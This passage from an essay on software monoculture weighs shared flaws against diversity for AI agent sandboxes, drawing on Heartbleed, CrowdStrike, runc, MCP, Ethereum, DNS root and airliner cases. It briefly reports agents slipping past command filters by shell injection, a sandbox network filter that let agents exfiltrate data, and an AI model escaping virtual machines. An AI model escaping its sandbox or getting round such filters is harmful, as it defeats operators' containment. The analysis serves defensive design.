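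This is a strong reply for office computers, which thousands of people set up in different ways, so a true monoculture may be hard to find among them. It is much weaker for agent sandboxes. An operator that starts 10,000 sandboxes from one saved image gives all of them the same version, settings and network rules, which creates a monoculture in a data centre within a few minutes.

Ranum (2005) called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" in a mailing-list message, *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, and pointed to the many versions of Linux as proof that variety raises the cost of administration.

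Other critics expected attackers to target whichever systems became popular. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, who recalled that viruses regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10%. He added that 16 of the 29 warnings about security flaws that CERT published the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products. Geer had already conceded part of this, telling the same outlet, "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad." Gartenberg's argument therefore counts against replacing Windows with another single system, but not against using a mixture of systems.

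The objection about cost is harder to answer. A company with three operating systems has to patch, monitor and staff all three. A PBS article warned that its staff would end up equally inexpert on every platform. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith compared the choice to an airline's. Airlines standardize their fleets because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft to guard against a design defect that would ground one of them. Charney's example was Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s so that any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any plane. Southwest accepted the risk that one order from the regulator could ground its whole fleet, because of the savings.

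The airline comparison leaves out the attacker. Cowan (2003), in *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, considered an intelligent attacker and still argued against variety. In his view, different designs work well against random faults, but two different systems take about twice as much effort to defeat as one and about twice as much to run, so neither side gains. That seems right if the attacker wants to compromise every system, but an attacker who can mount only one attack would compromise half of a fleet split evenly between two systems, rather than all of a uniform one.

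### Where Schneier and Ranum stood in 2010

According to Naraine, Schneier still thought in 2006 that the risk had grown since the report. His view had changed considerably by 2010, when he and Ranum wrote a pair of essays revisiting the question. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier still calls monocultures dangerous but finds three flaws in the analysis he had signed.

Schneier now agreed with Ranum that computers running the same software differ in many other ways. He pointed to the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. He also thought the original analysis had understated the cost of diversity. He said running two operating systems wouldn't cost twice as much as running one, because some of the expertise overlaps. But he considered one system that experts have locked down "far more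 secure" than two that less expert staff have configured.

Schneier's last objection was that only a little variety is practical for a company. South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". Worse, he wrote, a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a second system gives attackers another way in.

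Those last two claims depend on which outcome the operator fears, because variety makes it more likely that at least one machine is breached but much less likely that all of them are. Schneier's "weakest component" describes a network in which breaching one machine gives an attacker access to the others.

According to the security firm Securosis, Ranum's half of the exchange repeated that people patch at different times and that many systems are only loosely connected. Securosis agreed with his conclusion for different reasons, namely that companies had become good at recovering from attacks and that every vendor, large or small, made the same classes of mistake. Years of break-ins had also not brought down the Internet, which counts against the prediction of cascades but not against the worry about steady losses. Geer estimated that 15% of all computers were already under an attacker's control,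 a figure that eWEEK's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* described as "death by a thousand cuts".

### Which attacks variety helps against

The US Air Force planned to buy only desktop computers with virtually identical software. In October 2007, the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider brought together 18 speakers to discuss the risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. The table summarizes its findings, with examples for sandboxes in the last column.

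| Attack | What it exploits | Identical systems | Varied systems | Example for an agent sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Wrong settings | Safer, because experts can perfect one setup | Some machine is probably set up badly | A container with the wrong folder mounted |
| Technology | A bug in the software | One attack works on all | One attack works on some | A flaw in gVisor |
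| Trust | Other machines' trust in a breached one | Fewer kinds of entry point | The attacker can pick the easiest entry point | A stolen credential that opens a shared database |

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with the uniform desktops because configuration mistakes were probably the most common weakness. Attackers would then turn to software bugs, so the workshop also recommended adding automatic randomization. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination "a very sensible defense".

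The advice depends on how common each type of attack is. The participants had no data on that, though they believed the National Security Agency did. Distinguishing the types of attack is still useful because it explains why experienced people disagreed. Geer was thinking of bugs, while Schneier in 2010 was thinking mostly of configuration and trust.

Birman and Schneider also warned that software that runs many virtual machines on one computer is another monoculture, because an attacker who breaks it controls every virtual machine it runs. The same holds for the hypervisors under today's microVMs. They regarded widespread standards as monocultures too, since a mistake in a standard reaches everyone who follows it. Sommerfeld (2003) had argued in a mailing-list message, *Monoculture*, that shared code is the greater danger, because most exploitable problems come from errors in the code and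 not from the protocol it implements. The record of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts Internet connections, supports him, since only two of 14 serious flaws that let attackers run code or read data came from weaknesses in the protocol.

### Heartbleed

The next big test, also in OpenSSL, was the Heartbleed flaw, which became public in April 2014. A version released in March 2012 did not check the length of a message, so anyone on the Internet could read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and private keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the flaw affected 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, and at least 44 of the top 100.

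The range of products affected supports Geer's side of the argument. Apache and Nginx, two competing web servers, were both vulnerable because they used OpenSSL, as were several mail servers, databases and private-network programs. A buyer who had mixed suppliers could still have had the same flaw everywhere. A 50% cap on any operating system would not have reduced the problem, and even a 50% cap on encryption libraries would have allowed most of it.

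Variety did protect some sites. Microsoft's web server was safe, as were sites that used other encryption libraries. Some sites escaped because they still ran an older version of OpenSSL, the kind of accidental difference that Aucsmith and Ranum had in mind. Old software is a poor defence, however, because it usually has known flaws of its own.

The fix was a few lines of code that everyone could share. Within 24 hours all but five of the top 100 sites were safe, and within 48 hours all of the top 500 were. Smaller sites took much longer, and almost two months later 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. The patch also didn't undo earlier leaks. Among sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their security certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so their new certificates gave no added protection.

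Heartbleed complicates the argument for relying on one shared system and guarding it closely. Much of the Internet relied on OpenSSL, whose code anyone could read, yet the flaw went unreported for two years. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer blamed this partly on money, because hardly anyone pays for security reviews of open-source code. A standard sandbox would have the same problem, despite its many users, if every company assumed that the others were checking it.

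Geer called Heartbleed a common-mode failure, meaning one with a common cause. He didn't think OpenSSL was widespread enough to count as a monoculture on the scale of the Internet, yet the costs were already large. He no longer mentioned a cap on market share, as he had in 2003. Instead, he suggested slowing down new installations, requiring proof that a product is safe, or making recovery so fast that nobody notices the failure. He favoured products that their makers can update in the field, and do update often, so that attackers keep losing their target. But he saw a problem with instant recovery, which leaves no time for a person to check anything.

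### CrowdStrike

Ten years later, an automatic update caused the failure. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one of these routine updates at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The Hacker News (2024) explains that the company's validation had missed a mismatch in the number of inputs. The mismatch made the software read memory out of bounds, which crashed Windows.

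CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That was long enough to crash more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft counted 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows installations back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

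The harm was far out of proportion to that 1%. *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024) quotes a post in which David Weston of Microsoft explained that CrowdStrike's customers were enterprises that "run many critical services". Market share is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a monoculture is, and the 50% rule would have let CrowdStrike grow to more than fifty times its size.

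The CrowdStrike outage confirmed that identical systems can fail together suddenly and disrupt much of society, although it wasn't a cascade in the 2003 sense, because there was no attacker and nothing spread from one machine to the next. An airport or hospital that had split its computers between two security products would have kept some of them running. Sending the update to 1% of machines first would probably have worked as well, at a much lower cost. The fault crashed machines almost at once, so CrowdStrike could have stopped the release after about 85,000 machines had crashed instead of 8.5 million.

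### A flaw, a channel and a supplier

The word "monoculture" covers failures that need different remedies. Heartbleed came from a shared flaw. Thousands of operators had the same faulty code, but each installed and repaired its own copy. CrowdStrike's failure came through a shared update channel that let one company change millions of machines within minutes. Products can also share a supplier. If that company goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses control of its update-signing keys, all of its products may be affected, even if their code is different.

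A shared supplier and a shared flaw can occur separately. Apache and Nginx had different suppliers but shared a flaw. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that the Linux and macOS versions of its product did not use the faulty file and were not affected. Customers running Windows, Linux and macOS therefore had one supplier but did not lose all their machines.

Sandboxes can share code, a deployment channel, or a supplier, and the differences are easy to miss. Two cloud companies that both run gVisor share its flaws, but each decides when to update. A company that runs half its agents in gVisor and half in Firecracker has two code bases, but it still has a single channel if one deployment system changes the settings of both on the same night. Different code or fast repair reduces the danger from a shared flaw. Staged releases reduce the danger from a shared channel, and a second supplier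 that can take over reduces the danger of depending on one.

### Are computers like potatoes?

Geer's side used biological analogies throughout. Schneier's 2010 essay describes the Irish famine of 1845–9, when a single disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical potatoes. In the 2004 debate, Geer compared companies that used only Windows to farmers who grew only cotton and lost it to the boll weevil. Naughton's *The monoculture debate* includes an account by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who thought Geer's comparison had some power but that he relied on it too heavily.

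ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) objected that "computers are not potatoes". The most important difference is that a software company can change every copy of a program overnight, while a farmer can't change the genes of plants already in the field. Geer had anticipated some of this. He wrote that farms do grow monocultures successfully, but only with ever more fertilizer, pesticide and surveillance, and that the equivalent in computing is the labour of system administrators. That described patching well in 2003, but the comparison is much weaker now because an automatic update takes about as much work for a million copies as for a thousand.

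Software monoculture is more dangerous than the analogy with disease implies, because attackers choose their targets. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, diseases find their hosts at random, whereas a monoculture gives human attackers more reason to strike. Attackers can also prepare for variety, as Nimda's author did by giving the worm five ways to infect machines.

Survival also means something different in biology than in computing. Schneier notes that only about two of 50,000 lobster eggs survive to legal size, which is enough for the species, but no company would accept such losses among its computers. A population can survive an epidemic that kills most of its members, so the benefits of diversity in nature don't establish whether it is worth paying for in computing. The analogy supports only the modest and already evident claim that a flaw in every copy exposes every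 copy.

### What applies to agent sandboxes

Some of the old objections to variety are much weaker now. Organizations don't have to retrain office workers when they move an agent from gVisor to Kata Containers, and a common interface can spare programmers from rewriting their software. But operators still have to configure and monitor several designs. Birman and Schneider's argument about configuration may be stronger now, because a hardened container has so many settings to get right. A small operator probably does better with one setup that an expert has checked.

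The greatest change is that an operator can replace hosted sandboxes centrally. When a sandbox lasts only for a session, the next one can start from a repaired image. A company that controls its own fleet, like the top 100 websites during Heartbleed, should therefore be able to close a known flaw within a day. Sandboxes on developers' laptops are closer to the 3% of sites that were slow to patch, because each one depends on the operating system version its owner has installed.

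Fast replacement doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Google repaired its servers on the day one of its engineers found Heartbleed, but the code had been in use for two years by then. Replacing a sandbox also doesn't make a password secret again after an agent has sent it out. Geer's original worry still applies in these cases, although the agents usually have less opportunity to infect each other than office computers did. Operators can reduce that opportunity further by keeping the sandboxes off a shared network and giving each agent its own credentials. These measures also remove most of the advantage that variety gives an attacker who exploits trust.

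Central control also recreates CrowdStrike's problem, since a bad image can disable or open every sandbox at once. Staged releases limit the damage, but they leave the remaining agents exposed to a known flaw for a few more hours. An operator could also keep a second design ready and move its agents there if the first one fails. During Heartbleed, administrators couldn't switch off the faulty feature without recompiling the library, so most had to wait for the patch. A standby sandbox would let operators move their agents while they wait, without the expense of running half the fleet on it. But they can be reasonably sure the standby will work only if they run a few real agents on it all the time.

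## Records from systems in service: shared flaws and deliberate variety

A standby sandbox is useful only if it doesn't have the flaw that disabled the first one. Vulnerability databases give some idea of how often two products share a flaw, although researchers have mostly used them to study operating systems and ordinary applications. Other evidence comes from recorded flaws in parts that many sandboxes share, and from industries that have run deliberately different designs for decades.

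### Eleven operating systems

The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists known flaws and the products each one affects. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) used it in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* to find out whether the same attack could compromise all four copies of a service running on four different operating systems.

They took entries from 1994 to September 2010 for eleven systems from four families: BSD (a kind of Unix), Solaris, Linux and Windows. After removing unclear and disputed entries, they had 1,887 flaws, which they sorted by hand into kernel, driver, system software and application flaws. They counted a flaw as shared if its entry named more than one of the eleven systems.

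Leaving out applications, more than half of the 55 pairs of operating systems had at most one shared flaw that an attacker could use over a network. That count suits a locked-down server, but an agent in a sandbox is already running code on the machine, so flaws that require local access matter too. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) extended the data to 2011. Its counts show that 26 of the 55 pairs still had at most one shared flaw when local flaws were included. The table gives some of these counts, again without applications.

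| Pair | Flaws in each | Shared | Share of the smaller total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 269 and 159 | 125 | 79% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 115 and 218 | 49 | 43% |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 65 and 207 | 28 | 43% |
| OpenBSD and Solaris | 115 and 277 | 10 | 9% |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 65 and 269 | 1 | 2% |

Operating systems from the same family share a lot of code and many flaws, while those from different families share little code and few flaws. This pattern was stable enough to be useful for planning. Using only data up to 2005, Garcia and colleagues picked the four systems with the fewest flaws in common: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Over the next five years, only one network flaw affected two of the four, whereas four copies of Debian would have shared nine such flaws.

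This test suits the intended systems, in which four machines check each other's answers and the service survives if one is compromised, but sandboxes don't check each other. In the counts up to 2011, the four chosen operating systems had more than 700 different flaws between them, compared with 65 for Debian alone. An attacker who wanted to get into just one machine, no matter which, would have had about eleven times as many flaws to choose from. A fleet split evenly over the four would also have averaged nearly three times as many flaws per machine as an all-Debian fleet, because Debian had the fewest.

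### Products that do the same job

A sandbox is a single product, so it may be more like a web server or a word processor than like a whole operating system. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng examined 6,340 flaws published in 2007. Of these, 2,627 were in applications, and only 25 of the 1,825 applications affected had no substitute that did a similar job.

Han and colleagues compared the wording of the entries by computer and checked the matches by hand to find flaws that substitutes shared. They found 410 flaws that affected several applications, but the applications did the same job in only 29 cases. Those 29 flaws accounted for 69 of the 2,627 entries, or 2.6%. Switching to a competing product would therefore have avoided the flaw most of the time.

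Han and colleagues found working attack code for 20 of the 29 shared flaws, and in 14 cases the same code worked on all the substitutes. Some of these attacks could only crash a program, but they show that when two products share a flaw, one attack may work on both.

Running one product on several operating systems gave less protection. In a sample of 300 flaws, 137 were in products available for more than one operating system, and 116 of those 137 were present on more than one. An attacker would usually have needed different code for each system, which was a real obstacle in 2007 but is probably a smaller one now that AI models can adapt an attack.

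### What the entries leave out

Han and colleagues also found that different versions of Linux shared 71 of the 111 Linux flaws published that year, or 64%. This is hard to reconcile with the low overlap that Garcia and colleagues found for most Linux pairs, such as six shared flaws for Debian and Ubuntu. They attributed the low overlap to each version customizing its kernel, but acknowledged that they missed any flaw filed under the name of a kernel instead of an operating system. The database lists the Linux kernel as a separate product, and they found only 25 kernel flaws in Debian in 18 years, so they probably missed most kernel flaws. The 64% figure is therefore the better guide for sandboxes, which often depend on that same kernel.

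Labels are unreliable in other ways too. One flaw in the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, affected nine of the eleven systems in the 2011 paper and six in the later one. The person who reports a flaw may not have checked any other product, so a missing label can make two systems look more different than they are, and a label added just in case can make them look more alike. Old releases are often missing from the lists, which weakens another finding, that 85% of the pairs of Debian and Red Hat releases had no flaw in common.

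An entry also doesn't show whether anyone could use the flaw, or whether one attack would work on every product listed. Unreported flaws have no entries. Researchers look harder at popular software, so an obscure sandbox with no entries may be safe or just unexamined.

### Shared parts under agent sandboxes

Nobody seems to have done counts like these for agent sandboxes. The next best evidence comes from taking well-known flaws in shared components and tracing which sandboxes they could affect.

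| Flaw | Shared part | Sandboxes it could reach | Sandboxes it mostly missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty Pipe (2022) | Linux kernel | Containers, and process sandboxes such as those built on Landlock | gVisor and microVMs |
| Leaky Vessels (2024) and three more flaws (2025) | runc | Docker and most Kubernetes containers | gVisor and Kata Containers |
| VENOM (2015) | Device code from QEMU | Virtual machines on Xen, KVM and VirtualBox | Virtual machines on VMware and Hyper-V |
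| L1TF (2018) | Intel processors | Virtual machines on any hypervisor | Machines with AMD processors |

runc is the small program that actually starts a container. Docker uses it by default, and so do most Kubernetes services, so an operator who runs some agents in Docker and others in ordinary Kubernetes containers has two products and one runtime. When its maintainers announced three serious flaws in November 2025, cloud companies had to update many container services at once. gVisor and Kata Containers have their own runtimes and did not have to wait for the repair.

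A second runtime, youki, shares no code with runc and is written in Rust instead of Go. Its developers published fixes for two closely related flaws the same month. Both runtimes have to prepare the same Linux features in the same order, and both teams had overlooked similar cases. This overlap is expected from the programming experiments, but here it occurred in software that people use to contain untrusted code.

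Amazon reported that the runc flaws posed no risk of one customer reaching another, because it does not rely on containers to keep customers apart. Its Fargate service separates them with Firecracker microVMs. Layered diversity worked here because the second barrier did not contain the flawed code.

Virtual machines also share components. The VENOM flaw was in floppy drive emulation code that had been in QEMU, a widely used machine emulator, since 2004. Xen, KVM and VirtualBox users all depended on that code, though probably very few of them needed a floppy drive. Firecracker avoids this class of problem by emulating only a few devices. But Firecracker grew out of Google's crosvm, and libkrun, which OpenShell uses for its microVMs, includes code from Firecracker. These microVM programs are therefore related, as OpenBSD and FreeBSD are.

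They also need KVM. In 2021 Felix Wilhelm, a Google researcher, described a KVM flaw that could let a virtual machine on an AMD processor take over the host without relying on the device emulator. Switching emulators would not have removed the flaw. Only kernels from the preceding few months had it, so operators on older kernels avoided it by luck.

### Separate code with the same design

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and offers software kits that developers use to add it to their products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a weakness in these kits. To start a tool on the user's machine, a kit runs whatever command it receives without checking it. An outsider who can influence the command can therefore run programs on that machine.

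OX Security counts more than 150 million downloads of affected software and estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. It ran commands on six live services and sent more than 30 reports to developers. The company sells protection against such problems, and its highest figures are estimates, but the problem is certainly widespread. The kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust are separate programs, but all of them have the weakness because it is part of the design.

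Anthropic replied that this behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol. Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also called it intended, according to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They argue that a universal standard has to let developers start any program they like, and that whoever builds an application should check what goes into it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* adds that Anthropic changed its guidance to recommend using such connections with caution.

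This defence has some merit, since starting programs is the purpose of the function and a kit can't know which programs a user wants. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX Security's tests, so developers can make the function safe, but most had not. Of the ten products in OX Security's list of recorded flaws, only three had a patch when the list came out. A safer default in the kits would have reached nearly everyone, instead of leaving each developer to find and solve the same problem.

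According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, many flaws come from designs that several kits implement in the same way, so maintainers who receive a report about one kit have to check whether the others are affected. This is sensible, because writing the kits in four languages doesn't make their designs independent.

A common standard can spread repairs as fast as mistakes. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP had a major revision on 28 July 2026 and that all four main kits supported it by the end of that day. He worries that the revision leaves more of the security checks to developers. If he is right, the fast adoption spread a weakness.

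Developers can also make the same mistake without getting it from a kit. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (October 2026) reported that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city had all fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers. The flaw let an outsider make the server send requests for them. These organizations have little in common apart from the protocol and the job their servers do.

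Command filters also shared a flaw. Many coding agents check the text of each command against a list of forbidden text before running it, but the shell, the program that carries out the command, may interpret it differently. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarizes a survey by the security company Adversa AI, which got past the filters in ten of the eleven agents it examined. Only Continue blocked everything the researchers tried. An operator who ran the other ten side by side would have had the same weakness in all of them.

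Researchers at the company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that let an agent send data out through an approved server. Firecracker, which the product runs on, did not fail. When *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported the flaw in mid-October, it had not been fixed and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. E2B also runs on Firecracker but doesn't inherit a flaw in Vercel's filter. Other products may also be built on the assumption that an approved destination is safe. Anthropic's custom proxy failed in a similar way.

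### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum, the network behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, is probably the best example of different programs doing the same job under constant attack. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger, and no company runs the network. Since 2022, each participating computer has needed both an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which takes part in votes on the next block of the ledger. Different teams have written about five widely used programs of each type, in languages including Go, Rust, Java and C#.

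The voting rules make each client's market share unusually important. A block becomes final when validators (the voters) holding two thirds of the deposited money approve it. If a client with more than a third of the votes fails, blocks stop becoming final. If a client with more than two thirds has a bug, the network can finalize a wrong ledger, and the validators using that client may lose much of their deposits when they try to return to the right one.

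| Date | What failed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Two consensus clients, Prysm and Teku, became overloaded | Blocks stopped becoming final twice, for about 25 minutes and then for over an hour |
| January 2024 | Nethermind, an execution client with about 8% of validators | Those validators dropped out and the network carried on |
| February 2025 | Three execution clients had the wrong setting for a test network | The test network took two weeks to recover |
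| September 2025 | Reth, an execution client with about 5% of computers | Those computers stalled and the network carried on |
| December 2025 | Prysm, with about a fifth of validators | Participation fell to about 75% and 248 blocks went missing, but blocks kept becoming final |

In December 2025, variety kept a bug in Prysm from turning a short disruption into a serious failure. If Prysm's share had been twice as large, the bug would have stopped blocks from becoming final. In 2023, Prysm had a larger share and Teku had a similar problem at the same time, and blocks did stop becoming final. Lighthouse and other clients still kept adding blocks, so people could make payments.

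The test-network failure is more useful for anyone planning to diversify sandboxes. Although Geth, Nethermind and Besu are written separately in three languages, all three had the wrong address for one contract on that network, a configuration value of a few dozen characters. Together they had most of the votes, so the majority followed an invalid ledger while two smaller clients, Erigon and Reth, were right.

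For a long time, Ethereum also had less variety than its list of clients suggests. When Nethermind failed in January 2024, Geth had roughly 80% of validators by common estimates. The same bug in Geth could have finalized a wrong ledger. The scare led some large operators to change. Coinbase, which had run only Geth, moved about half of its validators to Nethermind. Nobody could order operators to switch, but published estimates of each client's share showed the danger, and the penalties gave them their own reason to care.

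Maintaining this variety takes considerable work. About ten teams have to implement every protocol change, test their programs against each other and agree on a date, which is one reason major upgrades have usually come only about once a year. The clients still share one specification and its tests, and most consensus clients use the same library to check signatures. A sandbox operator would also benefit less from variety, because sandboxes don't vote on a shared result.

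### The root of the domain name system

The 13 root name servers are 13 addresses, and 12 organizations run well over a thousand machines behind them around the world. These operators vary their hardware, software, locations, network connections and staff. Until about 2003, the root depended almost entirely on one program, BIND. NLnet Labs in the Netherlands wrote a second program, NSD, from scratch, largely to end that dependence. The operator of one root address switched to NSD in February 2003, and others followed.

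The benefits of the change are hard to measure because it mainly prevented failures. In 2015 BIND's developers repaired a flaw that let anyone on the Internet crash almost any BIND server. NSD didn't have the flaw. A root that ran only BIND would have depended on twelve organizations installing the repair before someone exploited the flaw.

Most recorded problems at the root have had other causes. In October 2002 a flood of traffic hit all 13 addresses for about an hour and disrupted most of them, but few users noticed, partly because other servers store the root's answers. In May 2024 the machines behind one address, run by the company Cogent, stopped receiving updates and gave out data up to four days old. The other twelve stayed current because they were run independently of Cogent's. Using different software would not have helped.

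All the root servers publish the same data, signed with the same key, so an error in that data would spread whether a server ran NSD or BIND. A similar error occurred on a smaller scale in October 2009, when a faulty script left a dot out of the entries for every name ending in ".se". Swedish websites and email addresses stopped working for about an hour, and for longer wherever other servers had stored the bad data. The servers also share a protocol. Garcia and colleagues found that a 2008 flaw in how servers accept answers from each other affected both Linux and Windows systems. The flaw didn't threaten the root servers, which don't look up answers for anyone.

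The twelve organizations pay their own costs, and the second program cost a modest amount because a root server does one simple job. NSD's developers replayed recorded traffic to both programs and documented every difference in the answers. Sandboxes do a much larger job, so a second implementation costs far more to write and compare with the first.

### Airliners

Airbus has used different flight-control computers in the same aircraft since the A320 entered service in 1988. The A320 has two computers of one type and three of another. The two types have different processors and manufacturers, and either can control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Each computer has two halves with separately written software. One half moves the control surfaces and the other checks the first. If they disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over.

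Bishop points out that such a pair is dangerous only if both halves are faulty. Real aircraft have had problems caused by mistakes that affected both halves.

In October 2008 a Qantas A330, whose computers follow the same principle, dived twice without warning over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A sensor unit was sending bad data, and the main flight computers' method for rejecting such data had an unforeseen gap. The computers' two halves were written separately but used this same method, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The crew landed safely, and Airbus changed the method.

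Boeing made a different choice for the 777, which entered service in 1995. The plane has three main flight computers, each with three different processors, and the programmers used different compilers for them, but the source code is the same throughout. Boeing had considered having separate teams write it, but the teams would have needed so much guidance on the requirements that their versions would have lost much of their independence. The company decided to put the effort into one version instead.

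The 777's most serious software fault of this kind was outside those computers. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines flight from Perth climbed steeply on its own because a sensor unit began using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew regained control and returned to Perth. Separately written versions of the flight software would have received the same false data.

Neither company's approach makes one aircraft different from the next. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost height, and at least 15 people needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the two types of flight computer if it was running a recent software version. In late November it told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft before their next regular flights. The A320 has excellent layered diversity but almost no fleet diversity, so a single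 bad update grounded planes all over the world. Airlines accepted the inconvenience because most aircraft needed only a few hours' work to go back to an earlier version known to be good. Nearly all were flying again within days.

Airbus has to write and certify several programs for a job that one could do, and maintain them all for decades. Agent sandboxes change every few weeks, and an operator running several versions would have to compare them again after each change. The Airbus arrangement is therefore much harder to copy than it looks, except for small, stable parts such as the component that decides which network connections to allow.

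### Counting the differences that matter

The records suggest counting the parts that sandboxes share for each possible failure, rather than the number of products. For example, an operator might run a quarter of its agents in each of Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers, but run all four on Linux servers with the same processors and send all traffic through one proxy.

| Flaw in | Share of agents exposed | Effective number of designs |
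| --- | --- | --- |
| runc | 25% | 4 |
| KVM | 50% | 2 |
| The processor | 100% | 1 |
| The proxy or its rules | 100% | 1 |

The last column is one divided by the exposed share. The operator gets the full benefit of its four sandboxes against a flaw in runc, but only half against a flaw in KVM, because Firecracker and Kata Containers both normally use it. If the operator has also set gVisor to use KVM, the exposed share rises to 75%. A fifth sandbox would not reduce the exposure in the last two rows. Buying some servers with a different make of processor, or putting a second, separately designed filter behind the proxy, would help more and might cost less.

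The rows should not be weighted equally, because processor flaws that let one virtual machine read another's data are usually hard to exploit, while mistakes in network rules are common and easy to exploit, even for an agent with no special skill. The proxy is therefore probably the worst place to have only one design.

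## Engineering results from hardening one design

Depending on a single proxy or sandbox would be less of a problem if it were very hard to break. Supporters of a standard implementation expect this because everyone's effort would go into the same code. This was an assumption in the earlier probability example, where the single design had a 4% annual chance of a usable flaw and each of the four designs had a 10% chance.

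Engineers can harden a design by removing features, trusting less code, testing continuously, fixing bugs quickly, and proving mathematically that it isolates programs from one another. Most of these methods work better when the design has many users. Removing features may get harder as the number of users grows, because each group wants a removed feature restored.

### Removing features

Amazon's engineers deleted more than half the code of Google's crosvm when they turned it into Firecracker, according to *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the emulator used to run many general-purpose virtual machines. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Firecracker doesn't emulate USB ports, displays, speakers or microphones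 because short jobs on a server don't need them. It also left out the BIOS and the PCI bus, which connects devices in an ordinary PC.

| | Firecracker | gVisor | QEMU with KVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 50,000 lines | A few hundred thousand lines | Nearly 2 million lines in 2026 |
| What it imitates | A few simple devices | Linux's system calls | A whole computer, with a wide choice of devices |
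| System calls it may make to the host, out of about 350 | 36 | 53, or 68 if it uses the host's networking | Depends on the setup |
| Recorded flaws by early 2026 | A handful | A handful | Several hundred |
| Main cost | About 2–8% of speed, slow network responses | Slow file access and memory management | Slower start, more memory |

*Firecracker vs QEMU* (Bunea, 2026) gives the current size of QEMU, and Browserbase reports Firecracker's loss of speed. Bunea and Browserbase both sell services built on such systems. The line counts somewhat exaggerate the difference between QEMU and Firecracker, because QEMU supports many processors and devices that an operator can leave out. QEMU is also about 15 years older than Firecracker, so people have had longer to find its flaws.

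Firecracker and gVisor have good security records, but both have had vulnerabilities. Firecracker had a memory error in one of its devices in 2019, despite being written in Rust. In 2018, gVisor's developers fixed a flaw that let a program rename files on the host. Most of gVisor's later recorded vulnerabilities involve crashes or network values that an outsider could predict.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 a cyber-specialized AI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not break out of Firecracker. The result comes from one tester using one machine. The model also crashed that machine from inside Firecracker, and the tester thought the model might have escaped with more time.

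These results support small designs more than shared ones. QEMU has had more users than Firecracker for much longer, but that attention did not make it the safer of the two. Firecracker's advantage comes mostly from one company's decision to support only a narrow range of jobs.

A universal sandbox couldn't stay that narrow. Some agents need a graphics processor or a desktop, which QEMU can provide and Firecracker can't. Firecracker's developers added optional support for the PCI bus in 2025, and in 2026 Amazon disclosed a memory error in that feature that might, under further conditions, have let a guest run code on the host. A universal standard would face many requests for such additions. Two or three small designs for different kinds of work might well be safer than one large design for all.

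### The code that remains

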